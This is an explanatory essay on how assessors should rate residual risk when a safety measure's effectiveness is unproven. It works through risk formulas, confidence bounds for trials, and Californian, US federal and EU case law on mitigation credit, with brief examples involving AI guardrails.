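# How to report safety measures whose effectiveness has not yet been demonstrated

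## What residual risk is, and when a safety measure counts as proven

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures have had their effect. People use the term when they must describe a possible harm before committing to a project, as in environmental reviews of dams and roads, medicine, industrial safety and, more recently, the reports that AI developers publish about their models. In all these fields, assessors often have to rate a harm that is clear enough when a measure against it has been promised or installed but nobody has yet shown how well the measure works.

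A *mitigation measure* is anything people do to make a harm less likely or less severe. AI developers usually call these measures *safeguards*. *Unmitigated risk* is the risk with no such measure in place. *Credit* is the reduction in risk that an assessor attributes to a measure, and most disputes about unproven measures are about how much credit they deserve.

### The assessment sequence

An impact assessment is a study of a proposal's possible effects, made early enough to influence the decision. Environmental assessment gained formal status in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Thirty years later, the field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), set out the usual procedure in *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*. It starts with screening (deciding whether the proposal needs an assessment)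 and scoping (deciding which effects matter), followed by alternatives, prediction of impacts, mitigation and an evaluation of significance. The remaining steps are the written statement, its review, the decision and a follow-up. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Voluntary Guidelines on Biodiversity-Inclusive Environmental Impact Assessment* has a shorter list in much the same order, which also ends with monitoring.

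In outline, the assessor predicts the harm, compares it with a threshold of significance, proposes measures and rates the harm that remains. A harm above the threshold counts as serious enough to need treatment or a justification.

IAIA calls for rating the significance of residual impacts before the approval decision and checking whether mitigation works after approval, during follow-up. An assessor can use evidence from similar projects or from trials, but evidence from the project itself arrives too late to inform the rating.

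*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses three corporate risk management terms from COSO, a body that writes guidance for company management. *Inherent risk* is unmitigated risk. *Target residual risk* is the amount an organisation is willing to carry, given the actions its managers have taken or will take. *Actual residual risk* is what remains after they have acted. A measure that is only planned has a target but no actual figure, so an assessor who reports the target simply as "residual risk" presents an aim as a finding.

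Standard definitions do little to prevent this. The entry *Residual Risk* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry dictionary, collects eight definitions from standards and guidance. Most depend on whether an organisation has implemented or applied its controls. One, from a 2008 guide for oil and gas producers, adds that the barrier "operates as intended", but none requires evidence that the control reduces the harm. The US Department of Homeland Security's entry lists "unmitigated risk" as a synonym for residual risk, the reverse of the sense given above, so readers have to check which sense a document uses. Residual risk also depends on whose measures are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has implemented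 all the remaining ones.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, defines residual risk more strictly, as the risk that remains after controls that somebody has tested and credited on evidence. The assessor must record it as an upper bound or openly decline to give a figure. Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method empirically. Still, its definition prevents assessors from counting untested controls, which the word "implemented" allows.

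### Four states of a measure

Take a software filter that screens a chatbot's replies for instructions on making a poison. It can be in any of four states:

- **Planned.** The company has announced the filter, or a regulator has required it, and it is not yet running.
- **In operation but untested.** The filter screens every reply, and nobody has measured how many dangerous ones it stops.
- **Tested under artificial conditions.** A team has sent it a prepared set of hostile requests and counted the failures.
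- **Demonstrated in use.** Evidence from conditions like those in which the filter works shows that it reduces the harm.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) gives assessors three separate things to determine about a control: whether staff have implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. People most easily confuse the second with the third. For example, the builder of a fish ladder beside a dam can follow the drawings exactly, and the water can run at the planned depth, but salmon may still not use it. An inspector who checks the concrete and the flow can confirm that the ladder is operating, but would need to count the fish upstream to establish whether it is effective.

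Srivastava's ladder for controls has four levels: present, designed, observed and verified. A control is "observed" when its measured effectiveness under stated test conditions meets a threshold the team set in advance, and "verified" when an independent party has confirmed the evidence. A verified control may still have been tested only in a laboratory, so an assessor needs to know both who checked the evidence and whether it came from the laboratory or the field.

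A safety measure's results in testing can differ greatly from its results in use. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in companies, defines a guardrail's residual risk as the share of risky test runs in which the forbidden final action still gets through. This measures risk only in the benchmark's runs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, gives the standard reason for caution, which is that guardrails trained on past attacks may generalise poorly to new ones.

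A measure that passes every trial in a small test may also still fail often in use. If it passes all *n* trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) at confidence level *c*. Srivastava calculates that, at 95% confidence, it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real operation.

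Evidence from use can mislead. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), a paper on risk from AI agents in finance, proposes estimating effectiveness as one minus the ratio of incidents after the measure to incidents before it. If unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after human approval is introduced, the estimate is 0.8. But anything else that changed that year, such as fewer users or better staff, also affects this figure. Running identical tests with the control off and on isolates its effect better. In Srivastava's invented example, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the control and in 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates imply a reduction of about 96%, but dividing the upper confidence bound with the control by the lower bound without it gives a ratio of 0.41, which supports a reduction of only 59%.

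### The formula, and an example

The usual arithmetic is short:

**residual risk = unmitigated risk × (1 − effectiveness)**

Effectiveness ranges from 0 (the measure does nothing) to 1 (it removes the risk entirely). Dixon presents the formula as a preliminary way to connect risk measurement to governance, and it obscures several things.

The unmitigated risk is itself an estimate. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a ransomware attack on a health database. They multiply a 70% chance that a known group targets the database by a 30% chance that the attack succeeds, which gives 21%. The 30% is based on internal tests and network scans. They warn that without supporting data, such an analysis is "little more than a guess".

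Effectiveness also varies with the threat. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) therefore assigns each control a separate value for each threat. Sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed environment, reduces exposure to unexpected code execution, while human approval reduces exposure to high-impact external actions. Coverage also matters, because a measure that applies to only some cases leaves the risk in the others unchanged.

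The failure rates of two measures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose one measure fails 10% of the time and the other 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail together 2% of the time. If the same cause defeats both, they can fail together up to 10% of the time. Srivastava recommends that assessors use this upper bound until somebody demonstrates independence.

For example, a project might have a 1% chance per year of a serious accident without mitigation, where the threshold of significance is 0.2% per year. The developer claims that a planned safety system is 90% effective, but the available evidence is compatible with anything from 0 to 95%.

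| Effectiveness | Residual annual probability | Compared with the 0.2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (top of the evidence range) | 0.05% | Below |
| 90% (the developer's claim) | 0.1% | Below |
| 80% | 0.2% | At the threshold |
| 0% (bottom of the evidence range) | 1% | Above |

The risk is half the threshold under the claimed figure and five times the threshold under the lower bound. Over ten years, the chance of an accident is about 1% under the claimed figure and almost 10% under the lower bound.

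The most important row is 80%, the break-even point. The project clears the threshold only if the system is more than 80% effective, and the evidence range includes values above and below that. The developer therefore needs to show that effectiveness exceeds 80%, not that it reaches the claimed 90%. Evidence that narrowed the range to between 82% and 95% would be enough. If engineers can stage emergencies that would certainly cause the accident without the system, then by the formula for clean trials, 14 successes in a row would put effectiveness above 80% with 95% confidence. Supporting the claimed 90% would take 29. The trials must still meet the condition about realism, which is the hard part for many harms.

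A measure against rare disasters can operate for a long time without anyone learning whether it works. If the probability of an accident is 1% a year, a decade passes without one about 90% of the time. If it is 0.1% a year, that rises to about 99%. Ten years without an accident are therefore nearly as likely with a useless measure as with a good one, and a before-and-after count like Dixon's would have almost no accidents to compare.

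### Three ways of giving credit

An assessor with this evidence can label the case in one of three ways.

*Full credit* means entering the claimed 90% and reporting 0.1%, which is below the threshold. This is reasonable for a demonstrated measure, but with an unproven one the assessor reports the developer's expectation as a finding, and readers can easily lose track of where the number came from. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025), a paper on login security, uses the same formula with effectiveness values drawn from public guidance, vendor reports and expert estimates, then runs 2,000 simulations for each policy and attack scenario. Repeating a simulation makes its average more stable but doesn't correct any optimism in the vendors' estimates.

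*No credit until the measure is demonstrated* means reporting 1%, above the threshold. This is a *conservative label*, a rating set at the more serious level because the evidence does not support a lower one. Californian environmental reviews call harms rated this way "significant and unavoidable". Srivastava's rules for AI systems similarly give a control credit only when there is evidence that it is effective, and they do not count an unresolved claim as safe. The 1% means only that nobody has shown that the safety system works. A careful assessor writes that next to the number, because readers could easily take it as a finding that the system is useless.

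*Partial credit with the uncertainty stated* means reporting the range, 0.05% to 1%, the developer's claim, and the fact that the evidence does not settle whether the risk is below 0.2%. This keeps the most information, but it misleads readers if someone reduces the range to a single figure. The midpoint of 0 and 95% effectiveness is 47.5%, which gives a residual risk of 0.525%. That looks like a measurement, although nobody measured it. A single figure is defensible when it comes from a bound on real data. If the developer had the on-and-off test described earlier, the supported 59% would give a residual risk of 0.41%, still above the threshold, whereas the raw 96% would give 0.04%.

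Giving an unproven safety measure too much credit creates false reassurance. If the measure does nothing, people near the project face ten times the reported risk, and because the harm appears to be below the threshold, no one has much reason to pay for a test or a second measure. Too little credit causes needless alarm, so a useful project stalls or is cancelled over a risk its developer had in fact dealt with, or the developer buys protection it did not need. If unproven measures never earn credit, a developer who installs one early also gets the same rating as one who installs none, and readers who see "serious" on every page eventually stop paying attention to it.

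*LatentRiskBench* counts both the harmful actions that a guardrail lets through and the harmless work that it blocks, rewrites or escalates. The second count is necessary because a guardrail that blocks everything has a residual risk of zero. Similarly, an assessor who never credits a safety measure avoids false reassurance but makes the opposite error of denying credit to measures that work.

Giving a measure credit has the lower expected loss when the probability that it clears the break-even point exceeds *R* / (*R* + *A*), where *R* is the loss from false reassurance and *A* the loss from needless alarm. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If false reassurance is nine times as bad, as it might be where the accident kills people and the alarm only delays a permit, the threshold is 90%. Real cases are less tidy because people dispute the size of both losses, and those who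 bear the accident are seldom those who bear the delay.

A project can proceed despite a conservative rating, because rating a safety measure and deciding whether to go ahead are separate steps. Srivastava records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separately, and allows a start limited in scope and duration while evidence is incomplete. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, however, even a limited start requires another control, backed by evidence, that keeps the harm from reaching people, so a developer whose only protection is the untested measure must test it first.

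## How American environmental reviews label harms that unproven mitigation may not prevent

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1970, California passed a similar law, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which applies to state and local bodies and to the private projects they approve. Federal law lets an agency proceed despite the harms it finds, but under a policy the California legislature adopted in 1976, agencies in the state should not approve a project as proposed if feasible measures would substantially lessen its significant effects. A California agency therefore has to decide how much its mitigation measures can be expected to reduce each harm, and opponents can challenge its conclusions in court.

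### The three labels

A lead agency, often a county or a city, is in charge of each Californian review. It must prepare an environmental impact report if the project may cause a substantial adverse change in the environment, and it labels each harm in the report.

| Label | What the agency claims | What it must do before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Less than significant | The harm is below the threshold with no mitigation | Support the rating with evidence |
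| Less than significant with mitigation | The measures will bring the harm below the threshold | Also adopt enforceable measures and a monitoring programme |
| Significant and unavoidable | Nobody has shown that all feasible measures together will bring the harm below the threshold | Also adopt every feasible measure and find that the project's benefits outweigh the harm |

The last label has the heaviest consequences, which the California Court of Appeal described in *King and Gardiner Farms, LLC v. County of Kern* (2020), a case about oil wells. For each significant harm, the agency must make a written finding. It can find that it has changed the project to avoid or lessen the harm, that another agency is responsible for doing so, or that specific economic, legal, social, technological or other considerations make the remaining measures infeasible. It must adopt every feasible measure,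 even one that will leave the harm above the threshold. A measure is feasible if it can be carried out successfully within a reasonable time, given its cost and the available technology, among other things. If the harm still exceeds the threshold, the agency can approve the project only by adopting a *statement of overriding considerations*, in which it finds that specific benefits outweigh the harm. It must also make the measures enforceable, for example as permit conditions, and set up a programme to monitor them.

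The monitoring is meant under the statute to make sure that developers comply with the measures, so it does not by itself show that an untested measure works.

An agency that chooses the milder label, "less than significant with mitigation," needs "substantial evidence" that its measures will work well enough. This standard is lower than it sounds. The California Court of Appeal's 2001 *Oakland Airport Decision*, formally *Berkeley Keep Jets Over the Bay Committee v. Board of Port Commissioners*, defines it as enough relevant information, with reasonable inferences, to make a fair argument for the conclusion, even if other conclusions are possible. Judges may not overturn a finding just because the opposite one would have been more reasonable. An agency can therefore rely fully on a measure that has no results of its own.

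Kern County, where wells produce about 80% of California's oil and gas, had mixed success with this standard when it reviewed a new drilling ordinance in 2015. The county claimed that conservation easements, which bar development on a piece of farmland, would make up for the farmland lost to drilling. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because protecting one field does not replace another. The county also planned to charge drillers a fee to fund pollution cuts elsewhere. It had not identified the projects, but the court accepted the local air district's experience with similar programmes as evidence that the fee would produce real reductions. That part of the decision is unpublished, so other courts generally cannot cite it.

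### How agencies word the serious label

Kern County labelled the harm to water "significant and unavoidable" because it did not know how well its measures would work. The ordinance was meant to speed up permits for a forecast 3,649 new wells of all kinds each year. Drilling uses fresh water, and the region had no surplus. The county expected the industry's annual use, 8,778 acre-feet in 2012, to rise by 2,983 acre-feet by 2035 (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Its measures encouraged operators to reuse the salty water that comes up with the oil. How much more they could reuse depended on the water's quality, the cost of treating it and the means of moving it, and the county called the extent "uncertain". It concluded that the harm to groundwater "would be significant and unavoidable with mitigation". It gave the harm to water supplies the same rating, partly because any improvement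 depended on agencies it did not control.

Fresno County used the same label for a different reason, which was that it was clear without a trial that its mitigation measures would fall short. Justice Chin (2018) examined the county's review in *Sierra Club v. County of Fresno*. The project, Friant Ranch, was a planned community with about 2,500 homes for people aged 55 and over. The county estimated that it would emit 117 tons of particulate matter, 110 tons of reactive organic gases and 102 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with significance thresholds of 15, 10 and 10 tons. To meet these thresholds, the mitigation measures would have had to remove about 87% of the particulate matter and more than 90% of each of the other two pollutants. The 12 measures included shade trees, efficient air conditioning and bicycle racks.

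The label "significant and unavoidable" covers both harms that will almost certainly stay above the threshold and harms that might fall below it. San Francisco's planning department uses SU when no feasible measure exists and SUM when the harm remains significant and unavoidable with mitigation. That distinction is useful, but Kern's groundwater and Fresno's air would both be SUM, so readers would have to check the text to learn why each harm got that label.

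When the Port of Oakland reviewed an airport expansion in the 1990s, it called the significance of toxic exhaust from aircraft "unknown" both before and after mitigation.

### Analysis before the label

California's Supreme Court had already ruled on how much an agency must explain in *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988), a case about a plan to move pharmacy research laboratories into a San Francisco neighbourhood. The university had covered the alternatives in a page and a half of a report of more than 250 pages. As Chin recounts, the judges held that even if the university was right that it had no feasible alternative, the report had to explain why in meaningful detail. They applied a test from an earlier zoning case, which required an agency to disclose the "analytic route" it took from evidence to action.

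The Port of Oakland expected flights to rise from about 470,000 in 1994 to more than 800,000 in 2010, but it declined to assess how the extra exhaust would affect people's health because, it said, no approved method existed for moving sources such as aircraft. Objectors sent it eight federal studies of toxic emissions from moving sources and a sample risk assessment of their own. They quoted an official of the regional air district, who said that a risk assessment for an airport was "certainly a doable exercise", and pointed out that the port's own consultants had used a method for judging significance in a review of San José airport. The port still maintained that no approved method existed.

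It had also based its emissions estimate on a 1991 profile of jet exhaust that included two toxic compounds. A 1994 profile, which state air officials considered more accurate, added six more.

Lastly, the port argued that its commissioners had found the effect significant anyway and had approved the project because of its benefits. The California Court of Appeal replied that this had "the process exactly backward" and was a "legally impermissible easy road to CEQA compliance". An agency has to study a harm before it can weigh it against a project's benefits. Because there was no single accepted method, the port had to learn about the methods that were available. It could declare the question too speculative to answer only after a thorough investigation.

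The same judges excused the port for leaving another question open. Federal aviation officials had not yet decided how the expansion would have to comply with the state's air quality plan, and no further study by the port could have settled that. An agency may leave a question open only if it has tried to find the answer and cannot.

### Deferred mitigation

An agency *defers* mitigation when it approves a project and leaves the content of a measure for later. Under the current CEQA Guidelines, the state regulations that implement the Act, formulation of mitigation measures "shall not be deferred until some future time". Until the end of 2018, the Guidelines used "should" instead of "shall". An agency may still develop the details after approval if including them in the review is impractical or infeasible, but it must commit to the mitigation, adopt specific performance standards that the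 mitigation will achieve, and identify the types of action that could feasibly achieve those standards.

Judges had worked out much of this case by case. In 2008, the California Court of Appeal considered a quarry that might have drained its neighbours' wells. Madera County had required the operator to replace any lost water, with bottled drinking water if necessary, but the court treated this as a goal, not a performance standard. In 2013 it took the same view of a state agency's promise that new fuel rules would cause no increase in nitrogen oxides. The distinction is fine, since "no increase" sounds measurable, but the judges wanted a commitment to specific criteria for evaluating whether the later measures worked.

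The California Court of Appeal's *Madera Oversight Coalition, Inc. v. County of Madera* (2011) applies the rule to the facts that mitigation depends on. A developer planned up to 5,190 homes on land with archaeological remains. One of the county's "mitigation measures" was to verify later whether certain sites were historical resources under the Act. The court held that this unlawfully deferred the environmental analysis itself, because the county had not yet determined what the project might damage. Other measures amounted to a promise to choose the mitigation once an archaeologist had made recommendations. In an unpublished part of the decision, the court said the county should have postponed approval of the project until it had defined these measures and the public had been able to comment.

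### Counting mitigation as part of the project

An agency can also treat a measure as fully effective without stating what the risk would be without it. *Lotus v. Department of Transportation* (Pollak, 2014) concerned a plan by California's transport department, Caltrans, to realign about a mile of highway through Richardson Grove so that longer trucks could use it. The grove has redwoods 300 feet tall and thousands of years old. The work would take place within the structural root zones of about 74 redwoods of various sizes. Caltrans planned to dig with hand tools or compressed air near the roots, water the trees, have an arborist present and pay for crews to remove invasive plants. It described these precautions as part of the project and concluded that the project would have no significant effect.

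The trial judge accepted this. He reasoned that an agency could be unsure whether a project would do significant harm without precautions, yet quite sure that it would not with them. Pollak and his colleagues disagreed because Caltrans had combined two questions that the law keeps separate: whether the project would do significant harm without precautions, and whether the precautions would prevent it. Caltrans had given the depth of digging and filling around the trees but no standard for judging the damage, although a state parks handbook contained one. Without a rating of the unmitigated harm, readers could not tell whether the trees needed mitigation or whether other measures would protect them better. A finding of significant harm would also have required Caltrans to consider those other measures, including changes to the road.

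Pollak admits in a footnote that the line between a project and its mitigation is not always clear. Caltrans had chosen a porous road base that does less damage to roots, and it would make little sense to analyse the damage from a base nobody had proposed. Replanting and weeding, however, are plainly mitigation.

### Measures of uncertain effect

Fresno County wrote that its measures would "substantially reduce" the air pollution from Friant Ranch. Justice Chin, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, agreed with the lower court that this was a bare conclusion, because the environmental impact report contained no facts or analysis to support "substantially". The court nevertheless upheld the measures. A measure does not have to set a precise numerical standard or bring the harm below the significance threshold, but it must be "at least partially effective". The evidence an agency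 needs therefore depends on how large a reduction it claims.

The measures were also specific enough to enforce. One called for trees that would shade 25% of the paved area within 20 years. The county could keep the right to substitute equally good or better measures as technology improved, and the court did not regard this as deferral.

The county had more trouble describing the harm itself. Its report gave the project's emissions in tons per year and the health effects of ozone in parts per million but did not connect the two, so readers could not tell whether the project would produce enough ozone to make anyone ill. The county and the developer told the court that the available models did not allow a closer link. Chin took no position on the science but replied that the explanation belonged in the report, because the people deciding on the project had never seen the lawyers' briefs.

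In 2020 the California Court of Appeal took up the general question in the Kern County case. May an agency adopt measures whose effectiveness is uncertain and call them mitigation? The judges said yes, on these conditions:

- The agency finds, on substantial evidence, that the measures are at least partially effective, that it has adopted all feasible measures and that the harm will still exceed the threshold.
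- It adopts a statement of overriding considerations.
- Its report describes the measures that are currently feasible, and identifies and explains the uncertainty about how well they will work.

This is more permissive than the European rule for protected nature sites, which requires certainty before approval.

Kern County did not meet the conditions. Its board had written in one place that the measures would go into the project "to reduce" the harm and in another that they "could" reduce it. The judges pointed out that "could" allows for no reduction at all, and told the county to avoid the ambiguity next time. They accepted that the county had explained in general terms why the effect was uncertain. The decisive fault was that the report contained nothing about the technologies or techniques operators might use to save fresh water.

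The county had not settled what the mitigation measures were. Operators had to reuse more produced water and use less fresh water "to the extent feasible". The industry's five biggest users of fresh water were to develop a plan for further savings by 2020, but the county had not committed to adopting it. The target of reusing 30,000 acre-feet a year was specific, but it was only a goal. The judges found that the county had put off formulating these measures. They reasoned that if "to the extent feasible" were good enough, agencies would have little incentive to define mitigation more specifically in any review.

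They also found a separate fault, *delayed implementation*. Mitigation must be in place by the time an activity starts to cause significant harm, and the county had begun to allow drilling at the end of 2015, years before the plan was due. A measure that an agency finishes writing after approval can still protect against all the harm if it is ready before construction begins, but if construction starts first, nothing limits the damage done in the meantime.

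The oil industry argued that these defects did not matter, because the county had openly rated the harm as significant and unavoidable and had found that the project's benefits outweighed it. The court answered that the board had based this finding on a report that omitted information about both the measures and the harm. The county would have to correct the report before it could adopt any statement of overriding considerations. The judges ordered the ordinance set aside, but permits issued before the 30th day after the decision could remain in effect.

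### Whether the serious label is an easy way out

The main objection to labeling a harm "significant and unavoidable" is that it rewards agencies for not finding out whether their measures work. An agency that claims its measures work has to produce evidence, while one that uses this label seems to have nothing to prove and can still approve the project. The Port of Oakland and the Kern oil industry both relied on something like this reasoning and lost in court.

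Labelling a harm significant does lower the agency's legal burden. In the Kern case, the California Court of Appeal said that if the county had relied on its defective measures to claim a less than significant effect on water, the defects would have been reversible error. Because the county had labelled the effect significant, the court had to examine in more detail whether the defects had harmed the decision. An agency whose measures are doubtful is therefore on safer legal ground if it admits the doubt. That seems a reasonable incentive, since otherwise agencies would be safer overstating their confidence than being candid.

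The agency must still describe the size and nature of the harm, show that the measures do at least some good, adopt every feasible one and explain why their effect is uncertain. The label also keeps the agency looking for better measures, whereas a milder rating can end the search. Caltrans considered no alternatives to its precautions for the redwoods because it had found no significant harm. Kern County similarly relied on easements to protect farmland. After rejecting the easements, the judges held that the county should have considered other measures, such as clustering the wells.

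The objection is stronger on testing. None of these rulings requires an agency to test whether an uncertain measure works, either before or after approval. The standard of partial effectiveness is easy to meet, judges defer to agencies on questions of fact, and the required monitoring covers compliance. An agency can meet every requirement the courts set and still not know, ten years later, whether its measures reduced the harm.

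### The weaker federal duty

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency only to discuss a feasible but unproven measure, which a Californian agency would have to adopt. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered a planned ski resort in a national forest in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer and the valley's air quality. Much of the mitigation depended on steps that state and county officials had not yet taken, and an appeals court had demanded a complete mitigation plan. The Supreme Court held that the Act did not require such a plan, or any mitigation, but did require a reasonably complete discussion of possible measures. Agencies must report the adverse effects "which cannot be avoided", and they can hardly do so without considering how far they could avoid them.

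Mitigation can matter more at an earlier stage of a federal review, when an agency may carry out a short assessment. If the agency finds that the project will have no significant impact, it does not have to write the full statement. Some agencies reach that finding only by counting on mitigation, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about it. In January 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, issued guidance on such "mitigated" findings. It advised agencies to rely only on measures they had the authority to carry out and could expect to have the resources for. It also advised them to set measurable performance standards, to monitor whether the measures were in place and whether they worked, and to consider further action if the mitigation failed while they still had decisions to make about the project. The guidance went beyond the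 compliance monitoring required in California, but agencies did not have to follow it.

The Council's withdrawal of its regulations took effect in April 2025. Those regulations included provisions from 2024 that had made parts of the 2011 guidance binding. The regulations that the guidance was written to interpret are therefore gone, and agencies now rely on their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of their reviews, and said that a flaw in a review does not necessarily invalidate the approval. *Robertson* still stands, and the duty to discuss mitigation survived the withdrawal of the regulations because it comes from the Act itself. However, opponents will find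 it harder to persuade a federal court that a discussion of mitigation is inadequate, and each agency's rules now largely determine whether anyone has to check that the mitigation worked.

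## The European certainty rule and the record of environmental mitigation

When a project threatens a protected nature site, European authorities have much less freedom than Californian ones to approve it with mitigation that might not work. The European authorities may count a measure only if they are sure enough of its effect, and they must normally refuse permission if they still doubt that the site is safe.

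The sites belong to Natura 2000, a network that EU member states maintain for threatened habitats and species. The rule is in Article 6(3) of the 1992 Habitats Directive.

### The test of no reasonable scientific doubt

An authority applies Article 6(3) in two stages. At screening, it asks whether a project is likely to have a significant effect on a site, alone or together with other projects. If so, it must carry out an "appropriate assessment", a study of the project's effects on the habitats and species the site exists to protect. It may then give permission only if it has established that the project "will not adversely affect the integrity of the site".

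The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, set the standard of proof in a case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. The Dutch government had licensed the fishing, and two conservation groups objected that it permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm. Dutch policy favoured nature only when there was "obvious doubt" about a project's safety, so the Dutch court asked the CJEU whether the absence of obvious doubt was enough to approve a project.

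In *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called *Waddenzee*, the CJEU held that an authority may permit the fishing only if it has made certain that the site will not be harmed, meaning that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". Inconclusive studies therefore count against a project. The court also held that, at the screening stage, an authority must carry out a full assessment unless objective information rules out a significant effect.

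The CJEU's test depends on what scientists can reasonably doubt on the day of the decision, and does not require certainty about the future. The court accepted that an approved project might later prove harmful even though the authority had made no mistake. In that event, Article 6(2) separately requires the state to prevent the site from deteriorating.

The judges did not express the test as a probability. If "no reasonable doubt" meant 99% certainty, the formula for weighing the two kinds of error, *R* / (*R* + *A*), would imply that false reassurance is 99 times as bad as needless alarm. People may accept that ratio when the last population of a species is at risk, but it is harder to defend for a small effect that would soon reverse.

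Article 6(4) allows a state to approve a project despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative, if "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" require it, and if the state takes all the compensatory measures needed to protect the network as a whole. The permissible reasons are narrower for the most endangered habitats and species. This exception resembles California's statement of overriding considerations, but it is harder to use because there must be no alternative and the state must compensate for the damage.

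### Which measures earn credit

The Directive does not mention mitigation measures, so the judges have had to decide which ones an authority may take into account. Their decisions depend on what a measure is for, how strong the evidence is and when in the process the authority relies on it.

The purpose of the measure was decisive in the CJEU's *T.C. Briels and Others v Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2014). The Dutch government wanted to widen the A2 motorway, which would damage 6.7 hectares of molinia meadow, a type of wet grassland, by drying out and acidifying the soil. It planned to improve the water system in another part of the same site so that a larger and better area of meadow could develop there. The government argued that the site as a whole would therefore not be harmed.

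The CJEU disagreed. An authority may count protective measures that avoid or reduce the damage a project does, but new meadow only compensates for damage that has already happened, so it belongs under the exception in Article 6(4). Otherwise, developers could avoid the exception's conditions by calling compensation "mitigation". The court added that the benefits of new habitat are very hard to forecast and take years to appear. It reached the same result in *Orleans* in 2016. McCann FitzGerald's *A Recent Decision on the Habitats Directive Considers Article 6 Requirements* explains that the developers in that case had not completed the new habitat when the authority assessed the project.

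A fish ladder, by contrast, does aim to reduce the harm. Germany had allowed a coal-fired power station to be built at Moorburg, near Hamburg, relying partly on a ladder to protect sites upstream. The impact assessment had no definitive data on the ladder and stated that only several years of monitoring could confirm that it worked. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU rules against Germany in habitats case* quotes the judges' 2017 conclusion that, when Germany gave permission, the ladder and the other measures could not guarantee "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the sites would be safe. The ladder might have worked well, but the judges gave it no credit because the evidence would arrive after the decision.

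The third question, timing, came up in the CJEU's *People Over Wind and Sweetman* (2018). Coillte, an Irish state forestry company, planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. The work could release silt into the River Nore, which is home to a freshwater pearl mussel found only in Ireland. The mussel's adult population had fallen from as many as 20,000 in 1991 to perhaps 300, and it had reportedly not reproduced since 1970 because silt on the riverbed starves young mussels of oxygen. Coillte's consultants wrote that a release of silt would harm the mussels. Coillte still decided at screening that it did not need a full assessment, citing the distance to the protected sites and the "protective measures" in the design. The Irish court noted that these measures were less stringent than those in the wind farm's own planning permission.

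The judges held that an authority must ignore protective measures at screening. If a project needs measures to protect a site, it is presumably likely to affect the site, and the full assessment should analyse whether they will work. The California Court of Appeal used similar reasoning when it rejected Caltrans's treatment of the redwoods. Under the European ruling, Coillte could still receive credit for its measures by showing in a full assessment that they would keep silt out of the river.

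The ruling changed practice in Britain. Local Government Lawyer's *Habitats Directive* recounts that courts in England and Wales had previously allowed authorities to count mitigation at screening. Cornerstone Barristers' *Mitigation measures must be IGNORED when carrying out screening assessments* predicted full assessments in many more cases. Authorities still have to decide what counts as a measure. *Natura casework guidance* from NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, allows them to consider features that are standard in all projects of a type and are not specifically intended to protect a European site.

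### The Dutch nitrogen programme

The Dutch government tried to give credit for measures nationwide. Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry fertilises the soil and lets a few vigorous plants crowd out those that need poor soil. In many Dutch Natura 2000 sites, too much nitrogen was already reaching the soil, and farming was the main domestic source. The rule from *Waddenzee* therefore made it difficult to permit any project that would add more nitrogen.

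In 2015 the Dutch government introduced a programme, the PAS, that combined measures to restore nature with measures to reduce nitrogen. It assessed the programme as a whole and then let new projects use up part of the expected improvement. A project depositing less than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, about 0.7 grams, needed no permit. One depositing up to 1 mole, about 14 grams, generally needed only a notification to the authorities. The government planned to monitor nitrogen levels and the progress of the measures every year, and to adjust the programme if results fell short.

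Environmental groups challenged the Dutch nitrogen programme in court. Uylenburg's *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS* traces the dispute to six permits for livestock farms. The Dutch court asked the CJEU whether the programme's assessment could count measures that had not yet been carried out or had not yet produced results.

The CJEU replied in November 2018 that an assessment may not include a measure unless its expected benefits are certain at the time. It said benefits might be uncertain mainly because the authorities have not worked out how to achieve them or because scientists cannot yet identify or quantify them with certainty. The court applied this rule both to measures designed for the programme and to improvements that would have happened anyway. Advocate General Kokott (2018), who advised the judges, had pointed out in her opinion in *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment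 UA and Others* that the authorities had not yet taken some of the measures.

The promise of yearly monitoring and adjustment did not change the judges' answer, because the government would learn that a measure had failed only after the farm or road was operating. The judges did accept that powers to inspect, penalise and even close farms were enough to meet a different requirement, the general duty to prevent deterioration under Article 6(2).

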